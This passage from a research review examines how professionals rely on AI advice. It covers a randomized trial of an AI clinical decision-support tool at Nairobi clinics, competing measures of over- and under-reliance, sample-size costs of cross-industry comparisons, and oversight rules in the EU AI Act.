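Recent experiments on medical advice have tested doctors in Sweden, Germany, Turkey and Pakistan, and the colonoscopy studies came from Poland, Norway and Japan. The claim that there is little evidence from other countries is therefore out of date, at least for Europe.

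But these studies rarely treat nationality as a variable. The Swedish experiment compared people by experience, and the German one compared them by confidence and disposition to trust. Because each was done in a single country, neither can show whether its results are specific to that country's medicine or hold everywhere.

Much European work also has aims other than measuring how often people follow wrong AI advice. In *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data*, for example, Pakianathan, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), working at institutes in Austria, Germany and Portugal, explored how people see such tools. They asked 16 health professionals to review a year of simulated heart-health data with and without AI summaries. The professionals found the summaries quick to use but worried about over-reliance.

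The experiment on teachers' contracts shows how local conditions can matter even in a study of one country. The names that trigger a stereotype depend on a country's history of migration, so a researcher repeating the experiment in Brazil or India would have to choose different names, and might find a stronger effect or none.

Studies that recruit people from many countries are often too small to compare them. *Cultural Dimensions of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Cummings-Koether, Durner and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 21 people of nine nationalities. Eight were German, while Brazil, Egypt, Nigeria, South Africa and Thailand had one participant each, which is too few to distinguish national differences from individual ones.

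The survey was a pilot that asked people how much they used and trusted AI but did not observe their decisions. Cummings-Koether and colleagues still conclude that it demonstrates AI use is "culturally contingent". They also report that language and age were the cultural factors that mattered most, although age differences exist within every culture.

Reviewers can also overstate a result. Romeo and Conti write that emerging evidence shows that culture influences how people rely on AI, and suggest that some populations may be more vulnerable to automation bias. They cite Ge and colleagues' survey of Americans and Chinese people, but that survey measured what people want from AI, not how they rely on it.

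Even large samples give a narrow picture if they all come from similar places. Horowitz and Kahn studied nine countries, none of them in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. In many of the countries they left out, a clinic may have no doctor, which could affect reliance on AI more than any difference in values.

### Fifteen clinics in Nairobi

The largest field study from a poorer country is *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), which tested an AI system at Penda Health, a company that runs primary-care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship, see most of the patients there. OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model the system used, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

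The system, AI Consult, checks the patient's electronic record as the clinician fills it in. A green tick means it has found no problem. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern that the clinician may open or ignore. A red alert marks a serious concern. The clinician must acknowledge it before continuing but can leave the decision unchanged.

Penda randomly assigned clinicians within each of 15 clinics to work with or without the system. In total, 57 clinicians had the system and 49 did not. The study included about 39,600 patient visits. (The abstract gives 39,849, but the two groups add up to 39,579.) Clinicians had a month to get used to the system before the main comparison, which ran from 1 March to 18 April 2025.

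A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated a random sample of visit records without knowing which clinicians had used AI. The error rates in the table follow from the published reductions.

| Errors in | Without AI | With AI | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient history and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22 to 41) |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1 to 19) |
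| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7 to 24) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7 to 18) |

The raters often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. Their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Because they did not know which group a visit came from, their disagreement should be more likely to hide a real difference between the groups than to create a false one.

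A more important limitation is that the raters saw only the written record. AI Consult prompts clinicians to record missing details such as vital signs, so some of the improvement may come from fuller notes rather than better care. Fuller notes could help explain why errors in history-taking fell most, but they explain less well why wrong diagnoses and unsuitable medicines also became less common.

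The study found no clear benefit to patients. In calls eight days after the visit, 3.8 per cent of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. About 60 per cent of patients had no follow-up data. Most primary-care patients also recover whatever the clinician does, so this measure would not easily detect better treatment.

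### Reliance on the red alerts

The study did observe one behaviour close to reliance. Penda recorded the share of visits "left in red", meaning the system's last check of at least one part of the record was still red. It also ran AI Consult silently for clinicians without access, which showed how often their visits would have ended in red.

| By the end of the study | Clinicians who saw alerts | Clinicians who did not |
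|---|---|---|
| Visits in which a first check was red | 35% | 45–50% |
| Visits left in red | 20% | 40% |

If every visit that ended in red had also started in red, the clinicians who saw the alerts resolved about 43 per cent of their red visits. Clinicians who saw no alerts resolved between 11 and 20 per cent, for instance because they added the missing information anyway. Most experiments on advice have no comparison group that works without the advice.

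Clinicians also appear to have learned from the alerts. In the AI group, the share of visits that started in red fell from 45 to 35 per cent (first row of the table), so clinicians were making fewer of the mistakes that set off an alert.

The left-in-red rate can't distinguish under-reliance from good judgment, because a clinician who ignores a correct alert counts the same as one who ignores a mistaken alert.

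| Colour of the last check | Visits with a diagnosis error | Visits with a treatment error | Visits with an error in the choice of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% | 29% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% | 33% |
| Green | 21% | 34% | 31% |

The physicians found no serious diagnostic error in more than half of the visits where the diagnosis stayed red, so many of the clinicians who left it red may have been right to do so. For the choice of tests, the colour had no clear relation to the physicians' ratings.

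A clinician who sees a green tick might stop looking for errors and miss those the system didn't flag, which are called omission errors. The physicians found a treatment error in a third of the visits in which the system had no concern about the treatment. That figure includes visits by clinicians who never saw the tick, so it doesn't show that the tick did any harm. A good test would use the silent checks to compare error rates, in visits that started green, between clinicians who saw the tick and clinicians who did not.

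### Pressure to follow the alerts

The clinicians made little use of the system in the first month, when they left almost as many visits in red as colleagues who saw no alerts. The reductions in diagnosis errors (6 per cent) and treatment errors (4 per cent) that month could have been due to chance.

Korom and colleagues found several practical reasons why clinicians ignored alerts. The system often responded too slowly. Some clinicians wrote up their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicine, so the alert came too late to change the prescription. In earlier tests, clinicians had found it awkward to reverse a plan they had just explained to a patient. None of these reasons involves distrust of AI, although an observer who saw only the ignored alerts might call it algorithm aversion.

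Penda made the system faster and began a campaign to increase its use. Experienced colleagues coached the clinicians, and managers told each clinician their left-in-red rate and how it compared with others'. The rate in the AI group then fell to 20 per cent. Because the software and the management changed at about the same time, the study can't show how much each contributed.

Clinicians in the same company, using the same software, also responded very differently to its alerts. At the 10th percentile, the share of alerts that clinicians left unresolved fell from 20 per cent to zero. At the 90th percentile, the share rose again towards the end of the study, and Korom and colleagues suspect that these clinicians had lost interest. In a survey, all the respondents with access to AI Consult said it improved their care, but 21 of the 57 clinicians did not respond.

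The campaign also gives clinicians a reason to satisfy the system even when it is wrong, because their managers track unresolved alerts. Penda reviewed the alerts and judged them generally good. Staff reported no case in which the advice caused harm, but such reports depend on someone noticing that the advice was to blame.

Penda's earlier audit of the system's first version found no harmful advice in the 99 responses it could score. The true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, which would mean 12,000 pieces of harmful advice a year across Penda's 400,000 annual visits, assuming one response per visit. The audit makes it unlikely that harmful advice was common, but the sample was too small to show that it was rare enough for a network of this size.

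Penda is also better equipped than many clinics in Kenya. It has had electronic records since 2017, and its clinics have their own laboratories and pharmacies. An older system of automatic reminders, along with other measures, had already raised adherence to national guidelines from 40 to over 90 per cent. A rural clinic with paper records could not use AI Consult in the same way, so even a study done in Kenya does not represent the whole country.

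### Good reliance without a second opinion

Jackson and colleagues argue that a clinician's trust in an AI system should depend on how well the clinician performs compared with it. In a clinic with few staff, the comparison also has to include anyone else the clinician could ask.

Suppose a clinical officer and an AI system both diagnose the same 100 patients, choosing between two possible answers for each. Both are right on 50 and both are wrong on 10. They disagree on the other 40, where the AI is right on 30 and the officer on 10. A senior colleague, if there is one, would settle 90 per cent of the disagreements correctly.

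| When they disagree, the officer | Right diagnoses | Wrong advice followed, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps their own answer | 60 | 10 |
| Follows the AI | 80 | 20 |
| Asks the senior colleague | 86 | 11 |

In a hospital with a senior colleague, an officer who always follows the AI loses six correct diagnoses. In a clinic without one, the officer gains 20 by doing the same, unless they can tell which of the AI's answers are wrong. A researcher who counted only how often the officer followed wrong advice would record complete over-reliance in both places, although always following the AI is a mistake only in the hospital.

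Many clinics fall between these two cases, with a colleague who can be phoned but has little time. Asking the colleague raises the chance of a right answer from 75 to 90 per cent on each disagreement. If the colleague can take only ten calls, the officer should save them for the patients whom a wrong diagnosis would harm most and follow the AI on the rest. The officer can also get a second opinion by sending a patient to a distant hospital, but only if the patient can afford the journey.

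Staff shortages also make errors harder to catch. There is less reason to check when a tired clinician must recheck a case alone, because they are less likely to find the mistake than a colleague seeing it for the first time, and when the queue is long, because each check keeps more patients waiting. But there is more reason to check if no specialist or pharmacist will see the case afterwards, because an error is more likely to reach the patient. So whether people in understaffed clinics should rely more or less on AI depends on the clinic.

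It also depends on how accurate the AI is there. In the example, following the AI is better than ignoring it only if the AI is right on more than half of the disagreements. A system tested in rich countries may not meet that standard elsewhere. Its advice can also be medically correct but impossible to carry out, and a clinician who rejects such advice is not under-relying on the AI. Penda, for example, had to adjust AI Consult so that it would not recommend tests the clinics did not have.

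Staff with less training do not necessarily gain the most from AI. Of the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, nine found that experts and non-experts benefited about equally, six found that non-experts benefited more, and two found that experts did. Most of the non-experts were junior doctors, who can usually consult senior colleagues.

Where clinicians have no colleague to consult, someone else can still monitor the AI system. Penda's clinical leaders could see what the AI recommended and what the clinician then recorded, across more than 8,000 checks a day. They could not give every patient a second opinion, but they could review a sample and notice if the advice got worse.

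## Why comparisons between industries are scarce

No study described so far can show whether doctors follow wrong advice more often than pilots or soldiers do. Bach and colleagues judged that they had found too few articles outside healthcare to draw conclusions about how industries differ. More studies of the same kind would help only a little, because studies in different fields vary in the measures they use, the difficulty of the tasks, and how often the AI is wrong.

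### The same decision under three names

Researchers don't share a term for how people work with AI. Of the 24 articles that Bach and colleagues reviewed, 13 used "interaction", "collaboration" or both, four used other terms such as "handover" or "partnership", and seven used none. Eckhardt and colleagues describe the state of research as "rather chaotic and unstructured".

Inconsistent names for results make studies harder to compare than inconsistent names for the subject do. Raees and Papangelis show how the traditional scheme, Schemmer and colleagues' scheme and the technology-dominance scheme label the same decisions.

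| First answer, advice, final answer | Traditional | Schemmer and colleagues | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong, right, right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| wrong, wrong, wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| right, right, wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |

A doctor who accepts a useful correction therefore shows appropriate reliance in one paper and a kind of over-reliance in another.

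Many studies in safety-critical industries record no decisions that researchers could label. In Bach and colleagues' review, 16 of the 24 articles used only subjective measures such as ratings and interviews, seven combined these with objective ones, and one used only an objective measure, eye movements. The two kinds of measure can give different results. In one of the studies, people who controlled a swarm of drones found a physical control device more demanding than a digital one, but their heart rates showed no extra strain. If researchers survey one industry and record decisions in another, a difference between the industries may come entirely from the method.

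### How a ranking can reverse

Suppose hospital staff accept 95 per cent of correct advice and 60 per cent of wrong advice, while operators in a power-station control room accept 80 per cent and 30 per cent. Each decision has two possible answers, so anyone who rejects wrong advice gets the right answer. The table compares the two workplaces on five measures.

| Measure | Hospital | Control room | Looks worse |
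|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice followed, share of wrong advice | 60% | 30% | Hospital |
| Right advice rejected, share of right advice | 5% | 20% | Control room |
| Right decisions, if both AIs are wrong 10% of the time | 90% | 79% | Control room |
| Right decisions, if both AIs are wrong 50% of the time | 68% | 75% | Hospital |
| Wrong advice followed, share of all decisions, if the hospital's AI is wrong 5% of the time and the control room's 20% | 3% | 6% | Control room |

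Nobody's behaviour changes between the rows. On accuracy, the ranking reverses when the AI's error rate passes one in three.

The used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues shows the same effect with real data. The AI was wrong in a quarter of the trials. Participants overrode right advice in 20.8 per cent of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7 per cent, so overriding did harm more than twice as often as good. They overrode 28 per cent of the right advice and 39 per cent of the wrong advice. If they overrode at the same rates with an AI that was wrong half the time, overriding would do good more often than harm (in 19 per cent of trials, compared with 14). With an AI that was wrong 5 per cent of the time, overriding would do harm almost 14 times as often as good.

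These calculations assume that people behave the same way whatever the AI's error rate, but people adjust. In the three-country drone experiment, for example, students agreed much less often with the less reliable target finder. So researchers can't convert one study's results to another study's error rate by arithmetic alone.

### Planted errors and real ones

Experimenters make AI errors common so they can see how people respond to them. The AI was wrong in about 20 per cent of the dermatologists' cases, for example, and about half the time in the aircraft experiment.

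Many systems in use make serious errors far less often than the AI in experiments. In the experiment with a commercial mammography tool, the AI had missed a cancer on 23 per cent of the images. In a screening programme, fewer than one woman in 100 has breast cancer, so even a tool that missed every cancer would miss one on fewer than 1 per cent of the mammograms. Other systems, such as the Epic Sepsis Model, whose alerts are mostly false, perform worse in use than the AI in most experiments.

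The gap between error rates in experiments and in practice therefore differs from one system to another, and so does its effect on behaviour. A radiologist who meets an error every fifth case may stay more alert than a ship's officer whose navigation system fails once in several years. An experiment that gave both a 20 per cent error rate would treat them equally, but the shipping company could learn little from it about how its own officers behave on the bridge.

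### Equal AI accuracy and unequal tasks

Giving every industry an equally accurate AI doesn't make the tests equivalent either. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment that used the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy for several tasks. Two of the tasks had the following results.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
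|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People and AI together did 4 points worse than the AI alone on hotel reviews, but 9 points better than people alone on birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that the results differed because people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. If the tasks had come from two industries, a researcher might have concluded instead that one industry uses AI well and the other badly.

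Researchers could choose cases on which radiologists and pilots score the same without AI help. But that might require unusually hard scans and unusually easy engine faults, which wouldn't be typical of either job. Even with equal scores, the AI's errors could be easier to spot in one task than in the other.

The few direct comparisons of domains are hard to interpret. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) found that people were significantly more likely to rely on AI in a medical task than in a sports-related one. They may have considered medicine more serious, or they may have known more about sport. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) compared medicine with academic advising and detected no difference in how much poor performance lowered trust. According to the paper, this does not establish that the two domains are equivalent.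 The comparison also concerned trust rather than reliance.

Researchers can also give different groups the same task, as Kahn and colleagues did when they showed cadets and the public the same kind of aircraft pictures. Giving those pictures to surgeons and pilots would show whether the two professions attract or produce people who treat advice differently. However, the surgeons would not be using their surgical skill, and the study would not show how they use AI in an operating theatre.

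### What a proper comparison would cost

Suppose researchers want to detect a difference as large as the one Kahn and colleagues reported, with error rates of about 9 per cent in one group and 4 per cent in the other. They want an 80 per cent chance of detecting it (80 per cent power) at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The standard formula gives the number of independent decisions they need in each group:

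n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.09 × 0.91 + 0.04 × 0.96) / (0.09 − 0.04)² ≈ 377

A slightly more exact calculation gives 380 decisions per group. Crossing three industries, four countries and two skill levels makes 24 groups, which need 24 × 380 = 9,120 decisions in total.

Those decisions would have to be independent, but 20 answers from one person are not, because someone who is cautious on one question tends to be cautious on the others. The usual correction multiplies the required number of decisions by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of answers per person and ρ is the correlation between answers by the same person. The table assumes m = 20.

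| Correlation (ρ) | Multiplier | Decisions in total | People per group | People in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 9,120 | 19 | about 460 |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | about 26,400 | about 55 | about 1,320 |
| 0.3 | 6.7 | about 61,100 | about 127 | about 3,060 |

Even at a correlation of 0.1, 20 answers from one person are worth only about seven from different people.

The number of decisions a study needs can rise much further if the AI is rarely wrong. Kahn and colleagues' figures are about 18 and 8 per cent when calculated as shares of the wrong advice alone, and telling those apart takes about 175 pieces of wrong advice per group. That requires 350 decisions per group if the AI is wrong half the time, but 17,500 if it is wrong once in 100 cases, before any correction for repeated answers. Most experimenters therefore give up a realistic error rate before anything else.

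The 9,120 decisions would allow a comparison between any two of the 24 groups, such as junior Kenyan doctors and senior French pilots. To compare only the three industries overall, researchers could pool countries and skill levels, and would need only 380 independent decisions per industry, or 1,140 in total. But the pooled result would be hard to interpret if the gap between industries varied with skill. Detecting a five-point change in that gap from one skill level to another takes about four times as many decisions as detecting a five-point gap.

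Showing that two industries are equally prone to error also requires a large sample. If both have a true error rate of 9 per cent, a study needs about 560 independent decisions from each to have an 80 per cent chance of establishing that their rates differ by less than 5 percentage points.

Twenty cases might take each participant an hour, so recruiting enough people is harder than getting enough of their time. At a correlation of 0.1, the full design needs 55 people at each of two skill levels in each of four countries, or 440 per industry. The studies in Bach and colleagues' review had 27 participants on average and 129 at most. Students are easier to recruit, but testing them on simplified versions of two jobs would not compare the industries themselves.

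### Records of real work

Workplaces produce far more decisions than any experiment could. Airlines record flight data, hospital software logs its alerts, and air-defence systems record the targets they track, but outsiders rarely see these records. Patient data are private, armed forces classify theirs, and US airlines share flight data with their regulator under programmes that protect the data from disclosure. Companies also have commercial reasons not to publish how often their products fail.

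Open records would still leave gaps. A log may show that a doctor accepted an alert, but not what she thought before seeing it or whether it was right. Researchers at the Nairobi clinics needed a comparison group and physicians' ratings to fill even some of these gaps.

Incident reports are more accessible, but industries collect them in different ways. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for US aviation since 1976. Pilots, controllers and other staff report incidents voluntarily, and NASA removes their names. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly, so a pilot can admit that she did not notice a wrong altitude because she trusted the flight computer.

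Manufacturers must tell the US Food and Drug Administration about deaths and serious injuries that a medical device may have caused or contributed to, and about certain malfunctions. Hospitals have narrower reporting duties, and doctors and patients may report voluntarily. Reporting works best when a device visibly fails. If software performing within its stated accuracy wrongly labels a scan normal and a radiologist accepts the result, people may see a missed diagnosis and never think of reporting the software. A radiologist who does report it may not know why she accepted the advice.

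Neither system records how often people used the technology without incident, so neither can provide an error rate. Differences in willingness to report can even make the industry with fewer errors appear to have more. Suppose pilots report one in ten of their errors with automation and radiologists report one in 1,000 of theirs. Then 500 reports from pilots would represent 5,000 errors, and 50 from radiologists would represent 50,000.

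### What the EU's oversight rule requires

A common legal standard could push industries towards common measures. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, on human oversight of high-risk AI systems, requires providers to design these systems so that overseers can remain aware of a possible tendency to over-rely on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. Overseers must also be able to interpret the output, disregard or override it, and stop the system.

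The article sets no acceptable rate of over-reliance and prescribes no test for it, so two companies could comply without producing figures that a researcher could compare. Puppart and Aru's experiment with school pupils suggests that awareness alone may not protect users.

Article 14 does not apply yet, because an amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and, for AI in regulated products, to 2 August 2028. The Act also treats industries differently. As adopted in 2024, it applied the article directly to high-risk AI in medical devices. For aircraft, cars and ships' equipment, it left oversight to each sector's own rules, which must take the article's requirements into account. It exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. A hospital, an airline and an air force could therefore use similar software under three different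 sets of oversight rules.

### One procedure in six diagnostic settings

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is within medicine. *Calibrating Reliance*, a paper by Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini for the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), combines studies of more than 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings. In every study, participants recorded a diagnosis and their confidence in it, saw the AI's advice and then gave a final diagnosis. The simulated AI was 78 or 80 per cent accurate in the studies for which the paper states its accuracy.

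Deference is the share of disagreements in which the doctor switched to the AI's answer. The automation bias score compares how many right answers doctors abandoned after wrong advice with how many they kept. It uses a logarithmic scale, where 0 means doctors were equally likely to abandon or keep a right answer.

| Setting | Deference | Automation bias score | Appropriate reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
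| Spinal X-rays | 44% | −2.0 | 39% |
| Heart recordings (ECG) | 32% | −1.5 | 17% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 30% | −1.6 | 30% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 27% | −1.2 | 35% |
| Endoscopy, small-bowel inflammation | 26% | −1.7 | 26% |
| Knee MRI | 13% | −2.1 | 27% |

The groups' ranking depends on the measure. Doctors who read heart recordings came second on deference and last on appropriate reliance. Those who graded ulcerative colitis came second on appropriate reliance and had the highest automation bias score, though the scores are too imprecise to establish a ranking.

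Cabitza and colleagues call automation bias negligible because every score is below zero. A negative score means only that when the AI contradicted a right answer, doctors kept the answer more often than they gave it up. The pooled score of −1.5 implies that they gave up about 18 of every 100 such answers. The other main finding, that doctors went wrong more often by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice, has better support. By the pooled estimate, doctors rejected about twice as many useful corrections as they accepted.

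Their measure of appropriate reliance is also poorly suited to comparing fields. It divides successes by all decisions, but when the doctor and the AI are both right from the start, it counts the case as a success only if the doctor's confidence rises. Excellent doctors with an excellent AI could score close to zero if they were already sure of their answers. So the pooled figure of 28 per cent does not mean that doctors misused the advice in the other 72 per cent of cases.

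The samples also differ in size. Endoscopy accounts for 274 of the participants, while seven specialists read the spinal X-rays and 12 radiologists read the knee scans. For the heart recordings, the paper gives a 95 per cent interval of 15 to 19 per cent for appropriate reliance, which may be too narrow. If each of the 21 participants read all 20 recordings once, the interval would be about 13 to 21 per cent even if their decisions were independent.

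Despite these weaknesses, the study suggests that comparisons between industries can depend on which tasks are chosen. The three endoscopy tasks used the same procedure and an equally accurate AI, yet appropriate reliance ranged from 26 to 35 per cent. That range is about as large as the gap between knee MRI and ulcerative colitis, which involve different specialties. A researcher who chose one task to represent each specialty could have found a large difference or none.

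### Combining studies after the fact

Researchers can pool existing experiments in a meta-analysis instead of running a new one. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

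The analysis tested many possible reasons for differences between studies, including the type of task, data, AI and participant, but not industry. One of the strongest factors was whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46), and when the AI did, the combination performed worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Two industries could therefore appear to differ only because one has better AI or less skilled participants.

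Two years later, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find, select and code the studies. Its October 2026 release covers 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The agents also record each task's domain, so the data could support a comparison between industries.

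Such a comparison would still have serious limits. Both analyses measure performance rather than reliance. Only 171 of the 1,955 results come from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The newer analysis excludes rule-based aids, simple predictive models and simulated AI, which rules out much of the cockpit research and many of the medical experiments with planted errors. It also tests one factor at a time, so it can't distinguish the effect of a domain from that of the participants or systems typical of it.

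Converting results to standard deviations doesn't make them equivalent, as the 2026 paper itself points out. Suppose AI raises accuracy by 5 percentage points among both pilots and clinicians, but the standard deviation of scores is 5 points for the pilots and 20 for the clinicians. The effect size is then 1.0 for the pilots and 0.25 for the clinicians, although the AI prevented the same number of errors per 100 decisions in both groups.

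### Whether industry is the right thing to compare

One could object that industry comparisons would be of little use even if researchers overcame all these obstacles, because reliance depends so closely on the task. "Healthcare" includes a radiologist reading a scan, a nurse responding to an alarm and a pharmacist checking a dose. In *Uncovering the dynamics of human-AI hybrid performance*, Göndöcs, Horváth and Dörfler identified 24 factors that influence how well people and AI perform together, and found that many depend on one another, often in non-linear ways. If each factor had only two levels, there would be almost 17 million (2²⁴) combinations. An industry-wide average would depend mostly on which few combinations researchers happened to study. The variation within endoscopy supports this objection.

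In *Beyond playing 20 questions with nature*, Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues (2024) describe a method that could help researchers compare industries, though their subject is behavioural experiments in general. They argue that meta-analysis can do little with studies that were not designed to be comparable. They propose that researchers instead list the features on which experiments on a question can differ, treat each possible experiment as a point in a "design space" defined by those features, and sample points from across it.

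For reliance, the features could be time pressure, the effort of checking, the AI's error rate, the speed of feedback and the user's unaided accuracy. Two levels of each make 32 combinations, which is manageable. Researchers don't need 380 decisions for every combination, because each decision helps to estimate the effects of all five features. If the effects add up, about 760 independent decisions in total would be enough to detect a five-point effect of any one feature. Estimating interactions between features would take more decisions, and Göndöcs and colleagues' findings suggest that there are many interactions.

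An air traffic controller and an emergency doctor could then be comparable because both have seconds to decide and no quick way to check, even though their industries have little else in common. Researchers could also test whether knowing the industry improves predictions once they know the features. If it does, something else about the industry matters, such as its training or professional culture. This test is limited because some combinations of industry and features hardly exist. Pilots must respond to an engine fire quickly, for example, so researchers can't fully separate the effect of working in a cockpit from the effect of having little time for such decisions.

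This approach depends on researchers recording the same things. Vaccaro and colleagues call for shared benchmark tasks, standard reporting and an open database of raw results. For reliance, the most useful record would be the first answer, the AI's advice, the final answer, the correct answer and the time taken for each decision. Anyone could then calculate every measure in the hospital and control-room example, whichever one the original researchers preferred.
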